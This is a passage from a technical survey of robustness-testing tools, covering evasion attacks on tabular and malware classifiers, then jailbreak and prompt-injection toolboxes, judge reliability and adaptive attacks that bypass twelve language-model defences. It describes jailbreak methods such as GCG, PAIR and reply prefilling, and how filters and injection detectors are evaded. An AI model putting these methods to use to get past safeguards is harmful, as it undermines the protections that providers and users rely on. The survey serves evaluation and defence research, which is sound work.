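is above zero. The name lfjx, with the ending .com left alone, has $v = 0$ and $\ell = 0.4$, so it scores 0.7.

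The attacker may substitute, insert or delete one character at a time. With 26 letters and 10 digits, there are 140 substitutions, 180 insertions and 4 deletions. Brute force scores them all. Four examples show the pattern:

| Change | Result | $v$ | $\ell$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a consonant with a vowel | lajx | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Insert a vowel | lafjx | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Delete a letter | fjx | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
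| Replace a consonant with another | lfjz | 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

In the second row, inserting a vowel also lengthens the name, which adds 0.05 to the score. A search guided by the model's output keeps lajx. In the next round it reaches laja, which scores −0.3 and evades the detector.

For the feature-distance mode, suppose PGD can change each feature by up to 0.3. It raises $v$ to 0.3 and lowers $\ell$ to 0.1, where the score is −0.05. The white-box attack has succeeded in feature space, but no real name has these features, because a one-letter name can't be 30% vowels. URET can still use the direction of the change, (0.3, −0.3). It looks for a name whose features have moved in a similar direction. Similarity is measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Replacing a consonant with a vowel gives 0.71, and so does deleting a letter. Doing both gives 0.88 and leads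 to a name such as lax, which scores −0.02 and also evades the detector.

### Mortgages, domain names and malware

In their first case study, Eykholt and colleagues attacked five models that approve or reject mortgage applications, using US data from 2018. They let the search change up to two of seven categorical fields and ran it on 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected applications. These are the results for beam search with classifier loss:

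| Model | Clean accuracy | Success, random ranking | Success, brute force | Time per application, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91% | 38% | 92% | 0.010 s |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95% | 14% | 58% | 0.044 s |
| Logistic regression | 69% | 34% | 100% | 0.007 s |
| Random forest | 81% | 27% | 100% | 1.462 s |
| Neural network | 83% | 36% | 100% | 0.724 s |

Brute force needed only 1.04 to 1.13 changes on average. Simulated annealing did better on the decision tree, at 97%, but it could make three changes instead of two.

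This problem is small enough for a tester to try every possible change. If each field can take any of its listed values, an application has 22 possible single changes and 185 possible pairs. That makes 207 predictions, compared with the 132 or so that the beam search can make. If none of the changes altered the model's prediction, that would prove the model robust to this attacker on that application.

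It is less clear who the attacker would be. The seven fields include age, race and gender, which an applicant can change only by lying. If a decision flips when only the applicant's race changes, the lender has a discrimination problem even if nobody attacks the model.

The second study used a neural network that detects machine-generated domain names from 20 numerical features. The search could make up to three edits to each of 2,000 names.

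| Method | Success, classifier loss | Time per name | Success, feature distance | Time per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, random | 23% | 0.09 s | 27% | 0.09 s |
| Beam search, brute force | 85% | 0.36 s | 56% | 22.8 s |
| Beam search, lookup table | 45% | 0.28 s | 50% | 12.4 s |
| Beam search, model-guided | 70% | 0.40 s | 43% | 0.61 s |
| Simulated annealing | 62% | 1.00 s | 26% | 1.00 s |

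Using the model's gradient made the best result worse and took about 60 times longer. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that some of PGD's target vectors match no real name. However, the feature-distance test also limited the change in each feature to 30% of its maximum, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, a tester who can see the model's scores has little reason to use feature vectors. They are more useful when the model returns only labels.

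The third study took that route with Windows malware. The tester could pack or unpack a file, add or rename sections, add imports, remove debugging information or append data to the header. HopSkipJump supplied the target vectors, and model-guided beam search made up to three changes per file. The search produced 38 evading files from 93 samples (41%). Eykholt and colleagues give no running time for this study. They also tested the files as transfer attacks by submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners, none of which the search had queried. The changes lowered the average detection rate there from 82% to 58%.

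### Training on inputs that can't exist

Adversarial training was the most dependable defence for images, so Eykholt and colleagues tried it on the domain-name detector. They compared training on feature vectors from PGD with training on altered names from URET, and tested each detector on altered names.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 19% |
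| With adversarial feature vectors | 82% | 29% |
| With altered domain names | 92% | 45% |

Training the detector on feature vectors raised its score under attack by 10 points but lowered its score on ordinary names by 10. Training it on real names instead added 26 points under attack, with no loss on ordinary names. However, the 45% may overstate the detector's robustness, since the detector had trained on names from URET's model-guided search and a different search might find more of the remaining weaknesses.

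Feature-level training sometimes works. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested it in three areas. For botnet detectors, PGD training worked perfectly. On one dataset, it raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100%, although none of PGD's examples satisfied the rules for network traffic. For a film-review classifier, training on misspelt words raised accuracy under a synonym attack only from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on synonyms raised it to 17.7%. For malware, unrealistic examples didn't help.

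Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction and size of the changes. On botnet traffic, PGD moved the features in nearly the same direction as the realistic attack. On malware, it moved them in different directions and not as far. Developers would want the shortcut to work because PGD is much faster. It took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while the realistic attack took 45 seconds. But developers can only find out whether the shortcut has worked by testing with realistic examples.

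In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement-learning attacker to make only changes that real malware could make, then retrained the detector on the results. They used no feature-level examples. After several rounds, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. An attacker using other kinds of changes might still succeed.

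### What earlier frameworks could prove

URET was not the first tool to search a graph of transformations. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, gave each edge a cost and used the A* algorithm to find the cheapest route to a wrong answer. A* explores inputs in order of the cost so far plus a lower bound on the cost still to come. For a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the bound is the distance to the decision boundary when the attacker may change the features freely:

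$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1,$$

if the $\ell_p$ norm measures the cost of each edge. On the two-input model from the introduction, this formula gives the ℓ∞ distance of 0.4/3. Rules about valid inputs can only make the attack more expensive, so the bound is never too high, and the first adversarial example that A* returns is the cheapest in the graph.

That guarantee depends on white-box access, because the bound uses the model's weights. When only the model's scores were available, Kulynych and colleagues used hill climbing, which keeps only the best input at each step. Hill climbing can find an adversarial example but doesn't guarantee that it has the lowest possible cost.

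Kulynych and colleagues tested A* on a detector of automated Twitter accounts. Evading it took an average of 2.2 changes to an account. The usual distance measure, which ignores the rules, understated the attacker's cost by a factor of up to 26. They also priced the changes, at about $2 for a ghostwritten tweet and 2.5 cents for a like. With only paid changes allowed, 70% of the accounts could evade the detector, at an average cost of $35.70. The other 30% had no adversarial example in the graph. A robustness curve for this detector could therefore have dollars instead of ε on its horizontal axis.

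URET gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster searches and a wider range of inputs. A failed search is therefore harder to interpret, because there may be nothing to find. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a malware detector may catch every working variant of a file. Eykholt and colleagues reasonably object that the bounds of Kulynych and colleagues don't suit categories, but the graph itself can include them. The Twitter graph, for example, included the apps each account had used.

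Pierazzi and colleagues developed a theory of problem-space attacks and an attack on Android malware detectors. The theory requires a tester to specify which transformations are available, what the object must still do, what makes it look plausible to a person, and which clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, it must survive. Their attack transplants working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of that detector, typically taking minutes per app.

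They also prove that an attack on the object can exist only if an attack on the features exists under the corresponding limits. The true robust accuracies therefore have a fixed order, and a search like URET's adds an upper bound:

$$\operatorname{RA}_{\text{features}} \leq \operatorname{RA}_{\text{objects}} \leq \operatorname{RA}_{\text{URET}}.$$

A complete white-box test on the features would thus give a lower bound on the robustness of the whole system. But PGD is not a complete search, so its result may be higher than the true lower bound. The limits on the features also have to be wide enough to include every valid object. The limit of 0.3 in the domain-name example was too narrow because it excluded laja, whose vowel share rises by 0.5.

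### What "universal" leaves to the user

URET is universal in that its search works with any transformation the user can program. According to PyPI's *Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (for Evasion)*, it comes with transformations for numbers, categories and text, plus an example for program files. The user supplies the model, any feature extractor and the rules that link one input feature to another. For example, in botnet data the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Eykholt and colleagues report that ART and Counterfit can't enforce such rules.

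URET's results depend on how well the user writes these definitions. If a rule is missing, the search returns impossible inputs and the model looks more fragile than it is, while a missing transformation makes it look more robust than it is. Even when the rules for text are complete, a domain name such as laja may be unusable because someone else already owns it.

Programs are even harder. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that existing problem-space attacks on Android detectors were largely impractical, despite their developers' claims. Their own tool supports white-box and black-box attacks, and compares logs from the original and altered apps to check that both behave the same way. URET accepts any file that satisfies the user's rules, so users would need to add a similar check.

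URET has had little public development. In July 2026, PyPI listed only version 0.1. IBM did not release the model-guided ranking used in the experiments or the data for the domain-name and malware studies, so outsiders can rerun only part of the mortgage study.

Later tools have mostly specialised. *TabularBench* (2024) tests deep learning models on tabular data with an attack that combines gradients and search. *FraudBench* (2026) measures how conclusions about financial models change with the test protocol. The four requirements of Pierazzi and colleagues have stayed in use longer than any one tool, and *REPLICANT* (2026) still applies them to malware.

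AURORA, the tool that Silva and colleagues used on the intrusion classifier, includes five attacks for tables and reports a robustness score from 0 to 100. It gave the classifier 13 ("not robust") under the strongest valid attacks and 73 ("robust") under the strongest image-style attacks. The second score is higher because AURORA discounts impossible rows. However, the score averages three measures, and one of them, the loss of accuracy, still counts those rows in full. If AURORA had discounted them there too, the classifier would have scored almost 100, even though A2PM breaks it in under a second.

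## HarmBench and AdversariaLLM: toolboxes for language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't shift a token by 8/255, so the usual perturbation budget has little meaning. Realistic attackers can also write almost anything, and are limited by the number of queries they can make or the computation they can use. A chatbot's reply has no single correct label, so a tester asks for something the model should refuse and then decides whether the reply is harmful. A test can produce thousands of replies, so testers leave most of these decisions to an automated judge, usually another language model.

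A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. The model follows these instead of the user's instructions, and the user is usually the victim. Prompt injections can be easier to judge than jailbreaks, because the tester can check whether the model took one particular action, such as forwarding a message. Most research toolboxes have concentrated on jailbreaks.

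### What each kind of attack needs from the model

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, needs the model's weights. The attack adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for suffix tokens that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $t$ the agreeing phrase, the loss is

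$$L(x) = -\log p(t \mid x).$$

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows almost 640,000 single-token swaps, far too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would lower the loss. These estimates are rough because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The attack therefore runs the model on a random sample of the most promising swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) gives a running time of about 20 minutes per prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 graphics processor.

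GCG also works as a transfer attack. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suggest that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. TransferBench found a similar effect among related image classifiers.

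Other searches need only token probabilities. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) started from a handwritten prompt template, changed a few suffix tokens at random, and kept changes that made the model more likely to open with an agreeing word. Square Attack's keep-or-discard rule is the same, but here it is applied to text. The search ran for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts. With templates and searches adapted to each model, the attacks succeeded on all 50 test requests against Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4.

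The Claude models did not return probabilities, so for most of them Andriushchenko and colleagues used an interface option that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, a kind of access that image classifiers don't offer. Providers can also remove access. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on a setting that influenced the reported probabilities, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed that setting.

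A third group of attacks needs only text replies from the target model. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and tries again. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports that PAIR needs several dozen queries per success and GCG orders of magnitude more. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that PAIR takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents on average.

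More access should never make the best available attack weaker, but published attacks that use gradients can do worse than those that don't. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, while Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% without gradients. The comparison is loose, since the two papers used different requests and judges, and some of the 100% result was due to a hand-written template. But it suggests that gradient search over tokens is much less reliable than PGD on images. A tester who calls a model robust because GCG finds little may be repeating the mistake researchers made with image defences before 2018.

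### HarmBench (2024)

By early 2024, papers on automated jailbreaks had used at least nine different test procedures. Many counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes apologies but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". This rule can count gibberish as a success, and it counts detailed instructions as a failure if they contain the word "illegal". Longer replies are also more likely to contain a listed phrase, and Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length alone could move the attack success rate by up to 30%.

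HarmBench fixed the length at 512 tokens and replaced the phrase list with a classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for the task. The classifier counts an attempt at the harmful behaviour as a successful attack even if, say, the code doesn't run, so that a model doesn't appear more robust because it is less capable. For copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the reply reproduces the original.

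The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which come with an image. Its first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Each method $g$ produces $N$ test prompts $x_i$ for a behaviour $y$, the model $f$ gives one reply to each, and the classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success:

$$\operatorname{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big).$$

No attack or defence was effective in every case. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, but robustness differed greatly between families. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods affect robustness much more than model size does.

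HarmBench also introduced R2D2, a model trained on prompts that GCG kept updating during training. GCG's success rate was 5.9% on R2D2 and 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The gain in robustness was smaller against PAIR and other attacks that don't resemble GCG, and Andriushchenko and colleagues soon broke R2D2 on all 50 of their requests with a prompt adapted to it.

HarmBench's figure of 31.8% for GCG on a Llama 2 model is also about 16 times the 2% in the PAIR paper. A standard procedure makes figures comparable within one benchmark, but not between benchmarks. *JailbreakBench* (2024) went further by archiving the successful prompts so that others can rerun them. It accepts white-box, black-box, transfer and adaptive attacks and scores them all the same way.

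### AdversariaLLM (2025)

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, released in November 2025. It has twelve attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a version of PGD, and seven datasets. Four of the datasets contain harmful requests. Two contain harmless requests that look dangerous. These serve the same purpose as clean accuracy for image classifiers, because without them a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The seventh is for research on the internal signals behind refusals.

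The PGD attack changes the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model instead of the tokens themselves. There may be no text that produces the vectors it finds, which is the same problem as with URET's feature vectors. The result is relevant to someone who holds the weights and can feed vectors in directly, but it is little evidence of what users of a chat interface could do.

AdversariaLLM records an attack's effort in forward passes, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, instead of using ε. It counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies. Best-of-N, an attack that sends thousands of slightly altered copies of a request, uses almost all its effort on sampling replies, while GCG in its usual form uses almost all of it on finding the prompt.

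The developers also found bugs in earlier code that affect published results. GCG works directly on tokens, but a user of a chat service can send only text, which the service splits into tokens. Some token sequences can never result from that step, for instance because the last token of the request and the first token of the suffix would merge. Earlier tools checked only the suffix and missed such merges. In 3,000 GCG runs, checking the whole conversation removed 2% more candidates and made a difference in 94% of the runs. Together with other tokenization fixes, this raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% with the same model, data and attack.

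Another bug made replies generated in batches differ from those the model gives one at a time. With the standard code, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token reply both ways only 19% of the time, and the new code raised this to 71%. R2D2's batched replies with the standard code typically differed from the first or second token onwards, so anyone who tested it that way was measuring replies that the model would not have given to a single user. The new code made the match slightly worse for Phi-3-mini, one of the six models compared.

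AdversariaLLM runs mainly on models with public weights, because many of its attacks need access to the weights. Its judges are in a separate package, JudgeZoo, which includes 13 judges from earlier work and warns the user when a setting differs from the original.

### The same replies under four judges

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on the same 596 replies, which three people had already labelled for HarmBench. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models given short instructions. Precision is the share of flagged replies that the human majority also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. The number of flagged replies follows from these two figures.

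| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 18 | 3% |

A paper could therefore report 53% or 3% for the same responses from the attacked models. Gao did not tune the instructions, and larger judges would probably do better than these three, but the table shows why readers need details about the judge.

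Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. The correction doesn't carry over to other tests, though, because precision depends on how many of the replies are really harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless replies, or 16%. Suppose a new attack really succeeds 5% of the time. The classifier would flag nearly all of that 5% and 16% of the rest, for a reported rate of 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 still leaves 17%. A better correction uses recall $r$ and the false alarm rate $q$:

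$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - q}{r - q} = \frac{0.200-0.160}{0.974-0.160} \approx 0.05 .$$

This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies, and there is good evidence that it may not. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that five of AdversariaLLM's attacks had drawn from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised judges, including HarmBench's, were right only slightly more than half the time. The title somewhat overstates the problem, because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that judges get right. But if a model refuses most requests, the doubtful replies largely determine its score.

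Judges are also models, and an attacker can fool them. Gao added harmless text around replies that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. At least one of four such additions changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the general-purpose judges, but in only 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier, perhaps because Mazeika and colleagues had checked it on replies that begin with a refusal and then comply. Gao then ran GCG, which needs white-box access, on the classifier's public weights and changed 21 of 30 verdicts, exposing a weakness that the black-box test had largely missed.

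### One reply or fifty

HarmBench generates one reply per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. Real services usually choose tokens partly at random, and a user can send the same prompt again. If a prompt produces a harmful reply with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^n$.

Suppose model A always gives a harmful reply to 20% of the test prompts and never to the others, while model B gives a harmful reply 2% of the time on every prompt. With one reply per prompt, the attack success rate is 20% for A and 2% for B. With 50 replies per prompt, it is still 20% for A but rises to $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%, for B.

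The same reversal occurs in real models. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran 250 steps of GCG on 100 HarmBench requests and then sampled replies.

| Model | Success with 1 reply | Success with 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, with deeper refusal training | 4% | 52% |
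| Llama 3 8B, with the Circuit Breakers defence | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 in the first column and less robust in the second. Sampling more replies also takes little computation. One GCG step takes as much as sampling about 92 replies, so the 250 steps take as much as sampling about 23,000. On Llama 3.1, sending the plain request 50 times with no attack succeeded 46% of the time, a higher rate than the full GCG attack followed by a single reply.

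Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mainly reduced refusals and did not make the remaining replies more harmful. This roughly fits GCG's loss, which rewards agreement. However, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores behaved in much the same way, and the researchers don't know why.

The score a tester should report depends on the threat. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) uses both the average judge score over several replies, which measures how reliably a prompt works, and the maximum, which measures how harmful the worst reply is. The maximum is appropriate when an attacker needs only one harmful reply and can recognise it.

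However, sampling more replies gives the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will record a false success on about $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of prompts that each receive 50 harmless replies. Real errors cluster on ambiguous replies, so the effect is usually smaller, but Best-of-N can collect up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. A tester who samples many replies should have people check at least some of the flagged ones.

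### Jailbreak Foundry (2026)

New jailbreaks appear faster than people can add them to toolboxes. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to do this work. One agent reads the paper describing an attack and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, taking an average of 28 minutes each. The researchers compared each attack's success rate with the published figure, under settings as close as possible to the original.

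The average difference was only 0.26 percentage points because positive and negative differences mostly canceled out. Ignoring the sign, the average difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. Results for six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10 points.

The procedure also favours a higher average. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published result, another agent looked for the fault and tried to repair it, but attacks that beat their published results got no such check. On the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this step reduced the mean gap from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the overall average would have been almost two points lower. The reproductions are still good enough to be useful, and the gaps depend as much on the original papers as on the agents. In a test on five attacks,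 the agents averaged 66.5% success with only the paper and 86.3% when they could also read its code, compared with the 77.0% that the papers reported. Details that papers leave out, such as how often to retry, can evidently change the success rate by about 20 points.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one dataset and one judge, GPT-4o. Here are the results for two of OpenAI's 2025 models:

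| Model | Average over 30 attacks | Strongest attack | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 82% | 15 |

GPT-OSS-120B looks three times as robust as the other model when results are averaged over attacks, but the strongest attack succeeds most of the time on both, so Carlini's objection to such averaging applies here too.

Foundry covers only text attacks that work without gradients, and Fang and colleagues say that adding white-box attacks would require a different interface. Most attackers can use only gradient-free attacks on GPT-5.1 anyway. But the weights of GPT-OSS-120B are public, so an attacker could also run GCG on it or retrain it to stop refusing, and even the 82% may understate the risk.

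### Tools for deployed systems

Companies that test a finished product can usually only send prompts and read the replies, and the tools they use in 2026 are designed for that. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak has more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to cause a particular failure, and separate detectors that check the replies. The failures include jailbreaks, prompt injections, leaked data and mentions of software packages that don't exist. The target can be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial service or any web address that accepts and returns text.

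By default, garak samples five replies per prompt and reports the share of all replies that pass. For model B in the example above, it would report a failure rate of about 2%, although 64% of the prompts produce a harmful reply within 50 tries. The corresponding pass rate of about 98% is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that a persistent attacker fails.

Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on generative models, including conversations in which one model attacks another over several turns. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating language models. The tester supplies the tasks and the scoring method, and can also test agents that use tools. PyRIT and Inspect can both connect to many commercial models, and most tests built with them need only text.

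These tools can test parts of a system that AdversariaLLM leaves out. AdversariaLLM is designed on the assumption that any defence is built into the model, whereas garak can test a full application, including filters that block a request before it reaches the model. If GCG breaks a model but garak finds almost no problems in the product built on it, the filter may be stopping the attacks, or garak's prompts may be too weak. Some garak probes adapt to the replies, but many send fixed prompts, which a developer can train a model or filter to recognise. The tester would have to run the successful GCG prompts against the whole product, and then attack the filter as well, to tell which explanation is right.

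## The Attacker Moves Second, AutoAdvExBench and GPT-Red: attacks fitted to each defence

Garak's fixed prompts are an extreme case of testing a defence with attacks chosen before it existed, but more sophisticated tools do this too. If a developer then adjusts the defence until those attacks fail, a good score shows only that the defence resists the tool, and other attacks may still work. No universal test of robustness fully avoids this problem.

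For example, a tool that always spaces its score queries 0.001 apart finds nothing against the rounding defence from the introduction, but an attacker who has read that the defence rounds to the nearest 0.1 can widen the spacing to match.

### What the 2019 guidelines require

Carlini and colleagues made this argument in their 2019 guidelines for testing image defences. Researchers had tuned every existing attack on existing defences, so there was a good chance that an attack's default settings would work badly on a new defence. The guidelines therefore call for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. The tester should ask why the defence might stop the usual attacks, change them accordingly, and keep going until every plausible attack has failed. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

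Under these rules, the defender may still keep some things secret, provided each secret is easy to replace if it leaks and an attacker can't extract it with queries. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The rules also limit the attacker. If a defence is claimed to be robust only to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

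Adaptive attacks on image defences continued to succeed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in a 2020 paper. It also notes that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. They therefore tend to wait to publish attacks until they can break eight or more defences and point to a new kind of failure, so a developer with one new defence can't count on an outsider to attack it soon.

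### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers working on language models had largely overlooked these lessons. Many had tested their defences on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections. Others had run a general-purpose attack such as GCG, with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, fitted an attack to each of 12 recent defences.

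*The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes three levels of access: to weights and gradients in full, to output scores, and to the generated text or label alone. It sets no tight limit on computation because its purpose is to test whether a defence works at all, not to measure how much computation it takes to break.

All the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them, selects the most promising and updates the method before the next round.

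| Attack | Who or what proposes candidates | How they are scored | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A program that picks token swaps from the gradient | The model's loss | The tokens in the prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model | Mainly token probabilities, sometimes with a judge | The attacking model's weights |
| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | Written comments and a number from a critic model | The pool of attempts to build on |
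| Human | A person | The agent's visible actions and a success check | The person's ideas |

PGD on images fits the same pattern, with one candidate per round.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case, and it could read the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write eight new candidates at a time. It needed the critic's comments because, with only success or failure to go on, it could not measure progress and would be guessing at random.

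The table gives the results of the best automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special tokens | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
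| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

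Nasr and colleagues first tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with the fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to do office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

The rows can't be read as a ranking because Nasr and colleagues kept to each defence's original test procedure where they could. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested on HarmBench requests, while most of the prompt-injection defences were tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The rates also don't show how many attempts a success took. An attacker who pays for each query, or loses an account after a few suspicious ones, might do much worse. For that reason, Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

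They checked the successful attacks by hand, which was necessary because the score could rise without the defence having failed in any meaningful way. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text.

### Knowledge or effort?

The jump from 1% to over 95% reflects two changes, because the new attacks were fitted to the defence and also involved far more work than the fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues separate the two effects only for MELON, where a search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked.

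Knowledge of the defence therefore added 19 points, but repeated attempts on the defended system had already broken most of the cases. The results for the prompting defences are similar, since the kinds of attack that broke them also worked on the same models without them. This somewhat weakens the objection to universal tools, because a fixed search procedure run against the actual target produced most of the successful attacks in these tests, even though a fixed list of prompts was almost useless.

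The last 19 points still matter, because a developer who saw only the uninformed result would think MELON stops about a quarter of attacks. MELON also does poorly under the 2019 rule on secrets. In its second run, it replaces the user's request with a hidden one, then looks for actions that occur in both runs. A developer can easily reword the hidden request, but the informed attack relied only on the kind of task that request sets, which the published method reveals.

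### The contest with more than 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and they earned more points for shorter attacks. They broke every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack on a subset of the scenarios. It succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time on the same subset.

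The contestants' result is for the whole group, so a scenario counts as broken if any one of them broke it. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. The contest proves that working attacks existed in the 31% of cases where the search found none, which is what a tester needs to know. It doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the search.

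### Why text search overtook gradients

On images, a short program that follows the gradient breaks defences far more reliably than any person could. For language models, Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text instead.

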